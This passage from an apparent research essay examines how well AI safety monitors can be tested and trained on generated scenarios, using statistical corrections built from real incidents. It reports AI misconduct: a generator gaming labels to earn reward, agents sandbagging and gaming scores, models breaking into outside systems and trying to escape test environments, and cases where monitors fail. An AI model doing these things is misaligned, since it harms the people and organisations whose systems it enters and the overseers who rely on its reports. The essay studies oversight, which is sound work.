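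Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the records reproduced three findings from earlier research, and all three reappeared. Monitors did better on decomposition attacks when they could see the whole conversation so far, safety classifiers did badly on harms outside their categories, and monitors overreacted to text that merely sounded harmful. The first finding held for all nine models that ran both versions, but the users' messages came from the same collection in which earlier researchers had found the effect, so this was partly a second look at the same data. As Pramod and colleagues say, reproducing the three findings suggests that Gemma preserved some of the structure of earlier tests, but it doesn't validate the new findings about when monitors raise the alarm.

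Those new findings depend on Claude Opus 5's labels for the first harmful step in the decomposition records. A second copy of Claude labelled 40 of the records and chose exactly the same step in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, from another developer, did so in only 27. The copy made the labels look considerably more reliable than the outside model did. Most of the disagreement was about whether an action was harmful at all, which a third language model might not settle.

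The benchmark does not compare generators, since Gemma wrote all the new text. Having another model write a few hundred of the records would show how much the results depend on Gemma, but not how real tools reply or how real attackers behave.

### Human review

People's errors are more likely to be independent of a model's because people don't learn about the world only by reading text. Jia and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's labels with those of pairs of people, and GPT-5.4 gave the opposite label in 19 of the 128 episodes on which both people agreed. When two people agree with each other and disagree with the model, that is a good reason to look at the episode again. A second language model given the same criteria might have missed many of these 19 disagreements.

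To check the generated scenarios themselves, two reviewers from the same project rated 160 of them from 1 to 5 on the correctness of the risk label, the realism of the situation and the design of the tools. A reviewer passed a scenario if they gave it at least 3 on all three. The reviewers gave a pass in 307 of 320 verdicts (95.9%) and agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%).

The 91.9% agreement is no evidence that the two reviewers had a common idea of what a bad scenario looks like. There were 13 failing verdicts and 13 disagreements, so they never failed the same scenario. Two people who each failed 4% of scenarios at random would agree about 92% of the time. This doesn't mean the reviewers were careless, because chance alone produces high agreement when nearly everything passes.

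The 95.9% figure is more informative but also has limits. The reviewers were students with a background in artificial intelligence, and each spent two hours, or about 45 seconds per scenario. That is enough time to notice an incoherent story or a missing tool, but someone who had worked in a permit office might have raised objections that these reviewers could not.

Even an expert with plenty of time can only remove or correct scenarios when checking them one by one, and may approve every one without noticing that type D is missing.

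Shin and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials, when they gave GPT-4.1 only the role names. Doctors almost always appeared in life-threatening emergencies, judges almost always in courtrooms, and telemarketers only on sales calls. A reviewer who read only one of these stories would have found it plausible. The researchers noticed the pattern because they looked at the stories together and knew that doctors also attend training and answer emails. They added guidelines for each role, and three of the researchers checked whether each role's situations covered a broad range of everyday life.

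People can find gaps if they see the whole collection and know the subject well. Evaluators can ask experts for their own cases before showing them the generated ones. If 10 of 40 such cases have no counterpart in the generated set, the set lacks about a quarter of the cases those experts can think of. But hardly anybody is as familiar with misconduct by AI agents as people generally are with what doctors do.

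Reviewers who rate a scenario's realism also don't estimate how often it would occur. In the earlier permit-office calculation, the test would overstate the failure rate more than fivefold even if every generated scenario deserved the highest realism rating.

Filtering scenarios for plausibility can make a test worse, because some real events seem implausible until they happen. Before July 2026, a reviewer might well have rejected a scenario like the agents' joint attack on Hugging Face.

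## What happens when a monitor learns from generated scenarios?

Developers often train monitors on generated scenarios as well as testing them on such scenarios. In *RePolicy* (2026), for example, a language model writes complete records of safe and unsafe agents, including the users' requests and the tools' replies, and a safeguard learns from them. Developers can also aim the training at a monitor's weaknesses:

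1. Generate harmful scenarios.
2. Run the monitor and collect the scenarios it misses.
3. Retrain the monitor on those.
4. Generate new scenarios and repeat.

The invented example has misconduct of types A, B and D, but its generator never writes D. We now assume that each round of retraining halves the monitor's misses on A and B but does not improve its detection of D.

| Retraining rounds | Misses on A | Misses on B | Misses on D | Miss rate on new generated cases | Miss rate on real cases |
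|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 80% | 7% | 43.5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 80% | 3.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 80% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 80% | 0.9% | 40.4% |

After three rounds, the miss rate on generated cases has fallen to an eighth of its starting value. The miss rate on real cases has hardly changed, and it can't fall below 40% until the monitor learns about D.

To detect the problem, the developers need a set of real incidents that played no part in building the generator or retraining the monitor. Held-out scenarios from the same generator would not reveal it, nor would scenarios that a second generator writes from the same taxonomy, because neither set contains D. Even 20 real incidents would be enough to signal a problem. A monitor with a real miss rate of 40% would miss about eight of them, while one with a real miss rate of 0.9% would almost never miss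 three or more. As with predictive checks, the developers can't reuse incidents as a test once they have used them for retraining.

Such sets are rare. METR (2025) built one, called MALT, because it had begun using language-model monitors on its own evaluations and had no reliable labels to check them against. MALT contains manually reviewed records of agents that gamed their scoring or deliberately underperformed, along with confirmed harmless runs. Researchers prompted the misbehaviour in some records, and in others it arose unprompted. The unprompted records are the most useful here because no generator determined what the misbehaviour would look like. They still come from METR's test tasks, so they may lack kinds of misbehaviour that occur only in deployment.

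### A loop that went wrong

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), at Apple, ran a loop of this kind in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They trained a small language model to classify chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe, and picked out the training examples that were hard for it to classify. They then trained a larger model, the generator, on those examples, had it write 10,000 new ones and retrained the classifier on them. In a further version, they used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for prompts that the classifier got wrong.

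They tested the classifier on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. The F1 score is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. AUPR measures how well it ranks prompts by risk, regardless of where the alarm threshold is set.

| Classifier | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| After retraining on generated examples | 0.57 | 0.78 |
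| With a rewarded generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| With a second round of rewards | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The first retraining improved the ranking but lowered F1, so the classifier had probably learned something useful, but its threshold no longer suited real prompts. After the second round of rewards, both the ranking and F1 were worse than at the start. The first retraining did raise F1 slightly on three other datasets.

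The researchers read the generated prompts and found that the generator had been exploiting the way prompts were labeled. When asked for a safe prompt, it would write an unsafe one, or vice versa. Each prompt's label came from the request, so a classifier that judged the prompt correctly was marked wrong and the generator was rewarded. Retraining on these labels then taught the classifier to misjudge such prompts.

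As a monitor improves, label errors make up a larger share of its apparent misses, even if those errors are accidental. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scenarios labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the monitor correctly flags none of them. If it misses 7% of the other 980, that is about 69 real misses, so about 23% of its apparent misses are label errors. If it misses only 0.9%, that is about nine real misses, and label errors make up about 70% of the total. Developers who keep retraining the monitor on its apparent misses without checking the labels will end up training it mostly on mislabelled scenarios.

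In a separate experiment, Ilin and colleagues kept only the generated prompts whose numerical representations were close to those of real examples from ToxicChat. F1 on ToxicChat rose to 0.77, from 0.55 with a million unfiltered examples. The real examples were an external signal, but they came from the same collection as the test, so the filter might help less on prompts from elsewhere.

### Transfer to outside data

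Monitors can learn things from generated scenarios that also hold outside the generator. The closest test for AI agents is *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026). An agent schemes when it deceives people about what it is doing while pursuing its own goals. The researchers had two generators write 1,000 records each from a single definition of scheming. They used these records to choose and improve the written instructions for their monitors, which were language models.

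The monitors were then tested on 7,500 records of agents working with real software in sealed-off environments. In half of these, the agent also had secret orders to do something harmful, such as installing a back door. A program checked whether it had succeeded, so no language model supplied the labels.

The score was the average share of scheming that a monitor caught at false-alarm rates between 0% and 20%. Guessing would score 0.1 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The best of 45 combinations of instructions and model, chosen using only generated records, scored 0.853 with one generator and 0.866 with the other. Instructions that did better on the generated records mostly did better on the real software too.

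Storf and colleagues also repeatedly studied the records a monitor had got wrong, rewrote its instructions and tested it again. This helped when they started from a crude one-line instruction, but when they started from the best instructions, it clearly improved the monitor with only one of the two generators. After three rounds, each fix caused new mistakes elsewhere. Automatic rewriting did no better, and some of the heavily revised monitors got worse on the real software because they had adapted to quirks of the generated records.

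When the researchers tuned a monitor on 1,000 records from the real software instead of generated scenarios, it scored only 0.81. This suggests that much of the error behind the ceiling had a cause other than the generators, perhaps that the monitors were given only the agents' actions and not their reasoning. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it involved a single round of revision and only some of the environments.

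The test has two gaps. The researchers confirmed that every secret order fitted the definition of scheming they had given the generators, so they measured transfer from simulated tools to real ones but not transfer to misconduct outside that definition. They also excluded the runs in which an agent failed to carry out its secret order, about 49% of all runs with such an order, although a deployed monitor would have to deal with failed attempts too.

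McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested transfer with a different kind of monitor, an activation probe, which is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal state. A probe takes very little compute to run because the model has already computed that state while processing the conversation. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 messages from high-stakes and low-stakes situations, such as a dangerous building site and an argument about where to have dinner. The researchers trained probes on the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B to tell the two kinds of message apart, then tested the probes on six outside datasets, five of which contained text written by people.

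The main score was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The probes averaged 0.916, which is impressive for classifiers trained only on generated text. But at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

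GPT-4o also labelled the six outside datasets, and the researchers dropped every conversation that it placed in the middle of its scale or labelled with low confidence. So the scores measure how well the probes learned to reproduce GPT-4o's high-stakes labels on clear conversations. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on GPT-4o's labels and report that people who labelled a sample largely agreed with them. That agreement supports the labels on clear conversations, but a deployed monitor must also judge ambiguous ones. For example, if a monitor is right about 90% of clear conversations and 60% of ambiguous ones, and a third are ambiguous, its overall accuracy is 80%.

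The researchers had used parts of four of the datasets during development and left the other two untouched. In the untouched datasets, the probes beat all but one of the language-model monitors on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, but did worse than nearly all of them on messages about mental health. The researchers don't know why the results differed. They also found that a single word could cause a probe to give the wrong rating. It rated a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes until they deleted "emergency".

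Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting, taken from the outside datasets, clearly improved the probes. Probes trained first on generated messages did better than probes trained on the outside examples alone, even with 256 outside examples. *WorkIng* (2026) found a similar pattern in software that plans a car's path through highway roadworks. Models trained only on simulated driving had collision rates of 5.5% to 7% on real recordings, far higher than models trained on real data. But adding simulated data to the real data cut collisions by 18% to 45% compared with real data alone.

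### Misconduct missing from the training data

The tests so far mostly involved the same kind of misconduct in a new setting. To do well on type D, a monitor must recognise a new kind of misconduct. Earlier lie detectors did badly at this, and one suspected cause was their training on off-policy text, meaning text the watched model would not have produced itself.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) removed that cause in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They put language models in 12 types of situation that encouraged lying, such as having a reason to hide an ability or to agree with a mistaken user. They then trained Gemma 3 models to detect the lies in half of these types, keeping the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than an untrained model with a suitable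 prompt.

Whether a detector transferred to a new type of lie depended on superficial similarity to the types it was trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also recognised models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretended inability. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught this pretence, and training on more types at once did not help. The labels were uncertain, and about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. But label errors would probably have lowered the scores on familiar types too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The invented table assumed that retraining on A and B brings no improvement on D, whereas these results suggest a small improvement.

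*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports much better transfer with a different approach. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as assistant. Another language model wrote the training questions and answers, based on the assistant's real replies or on traits the researchers had planted in the assistant's hidden instructions, such as talking like a pirate. In a second stage, the observer practised predicting how the assistant would respond to a changed prompt, and the researchers checked its predictions against real responses. The training data therefore contained an external signal about the assistant, but not about the world it works in.

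All five tests used material unlike the training data: giving in to a user's opinion, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, making false claims such as having run a program, and letting values influence a numerical estimate. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a separate, more capable model that read the same transcripts. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647, so the data alone did not produce the result. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can use whatever the assistant computed.

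The observer also learned about one assistant's general behaviour without a list of harms, which may be why it handled unfamiliar harms. The evidence is limited. The researchers tested one model, with its reasoning switched off, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had only 40 cases. If half were positive, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a margin of error of about 0.1. When the observer and the outside monitor were both allowed to reason before answering, they scored almost the same (0.823 and 0.822). The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

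### Training on a model's own output

In the loops described so far, one model trained on another's output, but a generator can also train on its own output or that of its predecessors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse, which the researchers called model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and the remaining output becomes steadily less varied.

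If a kind of misconduct makes up a share *q* of the generator's output, the chance that *M* scenarios contain none of it is (1 − *q*)^*M*. A kind that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000. If it is absent, a perfect learner that sees only this batch will never write it again. If it is present, it could still be missing from the next batch. The chance that it has disappeared is 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

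Keeping real data in the training set prevents the worst of this deterioration. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed 10% of the original text into every round, the models deteriorated only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur if each round's synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) nevertheless warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in the literature. Under some, a model has collapsed only if its errors grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a much looser definition, under which a model has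 collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all their earlier data after each round, which they seldom do. But they take the loss of rare cases seriously, and this is the most important loss for oversight. Developers should include all their real incidents in the training data every time they retrain a scenario generator. This preserves the kinds of misconduct they have on record, but it can't add kinds that were never recorded.

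Judges can deteriorate in a similar way. Li, Sun and Deng, whose theorem on closed loops came up earlier, describe a judge that inferred what a user wanted from a reply, such as brevity or a certain format, and then decided whether the reply complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked reasonable at every step, so nobody reading one round's verdicts would have noticed the change. The researchers mention this case from ongoing work without giving figures.

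Random errors in a judge's verdicts largely cancel out in training, but a slight bias in one direction grows with each round. The direction is hard to predict. This judge became too harsh, while the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained on average scores drifted towards calling everything safe. In a testbed, a judge that grows harsher would make an unchanged agent appear to behave worse every month. Developers can detect this by having each new version of the judge label the same old records, preferably ones that people have also labelled.

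### Selecting scenarios by difficulty

A loop can also change the scenarios without changing the models. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) did this in *Implicit Intelligence*, a test of whether agents respect users' unstated wishes. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. One language model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder, perhaps by adding a deadline or a step that needed checking. This continued until an attempt failed or the loop reached its limit.

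After human experts revised and approved the scenarios, a "difficulty gate" kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. The final test has 205 scenarios, and the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them.

This is a sensible way to find failures. Testers may need thousands of random scenarios to see one rare failure, and a search that makes scenarios harder can find one much faster. If the aim is to show that a failure can happen, it doesn't matter how testers found the scenario. They should still rerun it, because a model that fails 10% of the time by chance has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. A loop that stops at the first failure may therefore stop at a scenario that is no harder than the draft.

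The failure rate on the selected scenarios is a different matter. Imagine a simplified gate with four equally good models whose failures are independent, which keeps a scenario if at least one fails and at least one passes. If each model fails a share *p* of all candidates, the share of kept scenarios that it fails is

(*p* − *p*⁴) / (1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴).

| Share of all candidates each model fails | Share of kept scenarios each model fails |
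|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.0% |
| 1% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 29.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

Models that fail once in 1,000 candidates get almost the same score as models that fail ten times as often. When failures are rare, a scenario usually gets through the gate because exactly one of the four models failed it, so each model fails about a quarter of the kept scenarios. That 25% depends on the number of models in the gate and hardly at all on how reliable they are. Testers who record the rejected candidates can work out the original failure rate, but only for the generator's mix of scenarios, which may differ greatly from what users ask for.

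Selection can also distort comparisons between models. In the simplified example, a fifth model that is just as reliable but was not used in the gate would fail only 1% of the kept scenarios, while the other four would each fail 25%. Real models tend to fail the same scenarios, so the difference would be smaller. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also checked that the selection did not disproportionately affect any one model.

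If developers keep only the scenarios that a monitor missed, its miss rate on them is 100% however good it is. *Implicit Intelligence* discards tasks that no model can complete, which is reasonable because such tasks may be unfair. But a similar rule for monitors would discard every scenario that all of them missed, and a harmful act that no monitor catches is the most important thing a test of oversight could find.

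## How can a few real cases correct many simulated ones?

Developers with even a few real cases can use them to correct a simulator's results. For each real case they need a simulated twin, meaning a reconstruction of it in the simulator. The differences between real cases and their twins indicate how far off the simulator tends to be.

Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 200 real harmful cases (10%) but only 12 of their simulated twins (6%), and also misses 7% of 10,000 further simulated cases. In the pairs, the simulator understated the miss rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 7 + 4 = 11%. Statisticians have long used this correction, which they call control variates. Prediction-powered inference, a newer, related method, uses a machine-learning model's predictions in place of a simulator's results.

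### The paired correction

Let *Y* be 1 if the monitor misses a real case and 0 if it catches it, and let *F* be the same for a simulated case. With *n* pairs and *N* further simulated cases, the estimate is

(average of *F* over the *N* further cases) + (average of *Y* − *F* over the *n* pairs).

If the further cases come from the same population as the twins, the two averages of *F* cancel in expectation and leave the average of *Y*. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the simulator is terrible, though it will be less precise.

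The two averages use different cases, so their variances add:

variance = Var(*Y* − *F*)/*n* + Var(*F*)/*N*,

where Var(*Y* − *F*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*F*) − 2Cov(*Y*, *F*).

Suppose the true miss rate is 10% for both real and simulated cases. Then Var(*Y*) and Var(*F*) are both 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the correlation between twins is ρ, the covariance is 0.09ρ, and Var(*Y* − *F*) is 0.18(1 − ρ).

The 200 real cases alone give a standard error of √(0.09/200), or 2.1 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.8, the correction reduces the standard error to √(0.036/200 + 0.09/10,000), or 1.4 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to √(0.126/200 + 0.09/10,000), or 2.5 points, so the developers would get a more precise estimate by using only the real cases. The correction reduces the standard error only if the correlation is above 0.51.

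A correlation of 0.8 is a strict requirement. When the monitor misses a real case, it must also miss its simulated twin 82% of the time, compared with only 37% at a correlation of 0.3.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the loss of precision by giving the simulated part a weight λ:

(average of *Y* over the pairs) + λ × (average of *F* over the further cases − average of *F* over the pairs).

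A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The variance is now

[Var(*Y*) − 2λCov(*Y*, *F*) + λ²Var(*F*)]/*n* + λ²Var(*F*)/*N*.

Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight,

λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*F*)],

which is ρ/1.02 in the example. Putting this back into the variance gives

(Var(*Y*)/*n*) × [1 − ρ²*N*/(*n* + *N*)],

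which is never larger than the variance from real cases alone.

| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, real cases alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error, full correction | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Best weight | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Standard error, best weight | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |

Adding simulated cases soon stops helping much. With a correlation of 0.8 and the best weight, the 200 real cases and 10,000 simulated ones are worth about 537 real cases. An unlimited number of simulated cases would raise that only to 200/(1 − 0.8²), or about 556. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) gives the same limit as the share of human labels that a language-model judge can replace. That share is at most the squared correlation, ρ², which is 64% at a correlation of 0.8 and 9% at 0.3.

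Developers also have to estimate the best weight from the pairs, and with few pairs the error in the weight can cancel the benefit. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the weighted correction helps only if the correlation is above about 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), where *n* is the number of pairs. The threshold is 0.10 with 200 pairs, 0.35 with 20 and 0.58 with 10. Developers with fewer real incidents therefore need more accurate simulators for the correction to help.

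### Robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method on a robot arm. One control program had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They tested it on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph.

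The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Using 60 real objects with simulated twins and 700 further simulated objects, the researchers got a 90% interval 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 from the real objects alone. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials. For a second control program with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When they tested that program only from three easy starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The robot did well from all three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

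The gains for cars were much larger. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 138 recordings of a car at real intersections, a simulated twin of each and 781 further simulated episodes to estimate the average distance to the nearest other vehicle. The simulator rebuilt each recorded scene, and the correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995. The correction cut the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without it, reaching the same variance would have taken 807 real recordings.

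For a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07, the same method cut the variance by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used some of the 200 pairs to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to about 0.6 but cut the variance by only about 6%. They say this is equivalent to running 38% more real tests, but they don't seem to count the tests used to train the network. Running about 6% more tests would have reduced the variance as much.

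### Where the further cases come from

The correction assumes that the additional simulated cases represent the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues met this condition only roughly. Their additional objects came from a separate library of 3D models, which they filtered to resemble the real objects. If a generator invents the additional cases, the correction can fail completely.

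In the example with misconduct of types A, B and D, the monitor misses 43.5% of real cases but only 7% of generated ones. Suppose testers collect a fair sample of real cases, half of which are type D, and generate a perfect twin of each. The monitor misses 43.5% of both, so the average difference between them is zero, and the "corrected" miss rate stays at the 7% measured on the other generated cases. Using the real cases alone would have given the right answer. Before applying any correction, testers can detect the problem by comparing the miss rate on the twins with the rate on the other generated cases.

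Replaying the openings of real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, comes much closer to meeting the condition. The condition is easiest to meet when only the judge is artificial. Suppose a language model labels 10,200 real records and experts label a random 200 of them. *F* is the model's label for a record, and *Y* is the experts' label for the same record. This requires no simulation.

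Testers can also correct directly for a judge's error rates. If a judge flags 90% of harmful records, 5% of harmless ones and 12% of all records, the true share of harmful records is (12 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 8.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the paired correction and shows when the paired correction is more precise.

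### Failures that never appeared

If a monitor catches all *n* real cases in a test, its miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate upper limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence. With 200 cases the limit is 1.5%, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 cases. The rule assumes that the cases are an independent random sample of real ones. Catching all of 10,000 generated cases gives a limit of 0.03%, but only for cases from that generator.

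The paired correction is subject to the same limit. If the monitor catches all 200 real cases and all their twins, every difference is zero, and the variance formula wrongly implies that the simulator is perfect. But by the same rule, up to 1.5% of cases could be ones where the monitor catches the twin and misses the real case. Even with a simulated miss rate of 0.1%, the real miss rate could be as high as 1.6%.

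A different problem is estimating how many kinds of case are still missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a simple estimate. If testers sort 1,000 scenarios into types and 40 of the types occur exactly once, the chance that the next scenario is of a new type is about 40/1,000, or 4%. This works because any of the 1,000 scenarios could equally well have arrived last, and only the 40 that share their type with no other scenario would have been new.

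The Good–Turing estimate helps testers decide when to stop generating scenarios, but it covers only the chance that the same source will produce a new type. If a generator writes only types A and B, it soon produces hundreds of each, and no type appears exactly once. The estimated chance of a new type is then zero, even though half of real misconduct is type D. The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide the types. If they count every scenario with a different tool as a new type, it may stay high however many scenarios they generate.

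### Sampling rare cases more often

Importance sampling makes rare situations common in a test, then weights the results to correct for this. If a situation has probability *p* in deployment and *q* in the test, each of its results gets the weight *p*/*q*.

Suppose 1 task in 1,000 gives an agent conflicting permissions, and the agent causes harm in 20% of those tasks and in no others. The true rate of harm is 0.02%. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about two harmful ones, and the standard error would be 0.014 percentage points, about 70% of the rate. If the testers instead give half of the 10,000 tasks conflicting permissions, they see about 1,000 harmful ones and give each a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is still 0.02% on average, but the standard error falls to 0.0006 percentage points.

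Weighting can't correct for a situation that the generator never produces, because there is no result to weight. In the example with types A, B and D, weighting restores A and B to their real shares of 30% and 20%. The estimated miss rate is then 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5%, which omits the 40 percentage points from D.

The weights should average 1, so an average of 0.5 is a warning sign. Testers often rescale the weights to average 1, which removes the warning and gives 7%. They also need to know the real shares to calculate the weights at all. Badithela and colleagues mention this difficulty in self-driving research, where an inaccurate model of real traffic can bias the result.

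Generating a situation very rarely is almost as bad as never generating it. If a situation makes up 1% of deployment but only 1 in 100,000 generated scenarios, each scenario that contains it gets a weight of 1,000. A batch of 10,000 scenarios has about a 10% chance of including one, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

### When no real case exists

For some harms there is no real example at all, and testers need a substitute.

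| Substitute | What it assumes | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents of other kinds | The next harm will resemble those that people discovered | Too many severe or obvious cases |
| Cases staged by independent teams | At least one team imagines what an agent would really do | Results depend on the staging |
| Earlier models' misbehaviour | New models fail in the same ways | New kinds of failure are missing |

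Past incidents are useful because nobody designed them for a test. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

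Anthropic also tested its monitors on three of the incidents. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have caught two and probably missed the third, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. This is valuable proof that the monitor can fail, but one miss in three is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but they were built for this kind of failure, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they catch other kinds.

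The way people find incidents also biases the collection. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had selected, so a monitor similar to Claude may perform better on the incidents found than on those missed. If a search finds 90% of obvious incidents and 10% of equally common subtle ones, 90% of the collection will be obvious incidents. Of the public incidents collected in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), 83% were of high or critical severity, partly because minor ones seldom reach courts or regulators.

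Staged cases can cover harms that have not happened yet, but their results vary greatly with how they are staged. Anthropic built three kinds of simulated scenario based on its own incidents and on the attack on Hugging Face. Its model Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a hacking exercise, tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs of another scenario, and never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic warns that its automated tester actively encouraged misbehaviour in the hacking exercise, and that models were correct when they concluded they were in a simulation. The three kinds of scenario are also not independent, because one company designed them all. Outside teams would help if they chose the harms without seeing the developers' taxonomy.

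Before a model is deployed, an earlier model's misbehaviour is a natural substitute for its own. Anthropic tested how well such behaviour carries over by restarting old transcripts just before a harmful step and letting other models take the next turn. In the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. But in an incident involving an internal research model, Opus 5 almost never declined. Testing a monitor only on the Mythos 5 incident would therefore have shown little about whether it could catch Opus 5's misbehaviour.

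Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, measure the gap between real and synthetic results on past tasks and use it to widen the interval for a new task. Suppose a company knows the real and simulated miss rates for 19 earlier agents, and the largest gap was 12 percentage points. If the new agent's gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it exceeds 12 points. If the new agent's simulated miss rate is 7%, the company can then be 95% confident that the real rate is at most 19%, ignoring sampling error. With only four earlier agents, the chance of exceeding the largest earlier gap would be 1 in 5.

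Tan and Zrnic tested this on American opinion surveys, using 33 tasks from an earlier survey as the past tasks. Intervals that treated a language model's answers as real were much too narrow, while the widened intervals contained the true averages about as often as intended. The method assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the tasks carries no information. Successive AI agents may well violate this assumption, because each tends to be more capable than the last. Tan and Zrnic prove that a small violation weakens the guarantee only gradually, but testers can't measure the violation without real data on the new agent.

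### Reporting a range

If testers have several plausible sources of test cases and can't tell which is closest to deployment, they should report the results from each. The results can differ widely, as they did for the monitor that Griffin and colleagues tested.

| Source of cases | Cases | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' generator | 10,000 | 7% | 6.5–7.5% |
| Another generator with its own taxonomy | 2,000 | 11% | 9.6–12.4% |
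| Earlier model's misbehaviour | 200 | 16% | 10.9–21.1% |
| Cases staged by an outside team | 100 | 25% | 16.5–33.5% |

Pooling all 12,300 cases would give a miss rate of 7.9%, which mostly reflects the developers' generator because it supplied most of the cases. The number of cases from a source depends on how easy they are to produce, not how realistic they are. A better summary is that the miss rate is between 6.5% and 33.5% if deployment resembles one of these sources or a mixture of them. This range is not a 95% confidence interval for deployment, because the sources are not a random sample of all possible sources.

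The range also needs an allowance for harm that none of the sources contain. If such harm makes up a share *u* of the total, the monitor could catch all of it or miss all of it. With *L* and *H* for the ends of the original range, the new range runs from

(1 − *u*)*L* to (1 − *u*)*H* + *u*.

If *u* is 10%, the range in the example becomes roughly 6% to 40%, and if *u* is 25%, it becomes roughly 5% to 50%. Testers can't get *u* from any of the four sources, so they have to state the value they assume and let readers try others.

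## What should a testbed for AI agents have to show?

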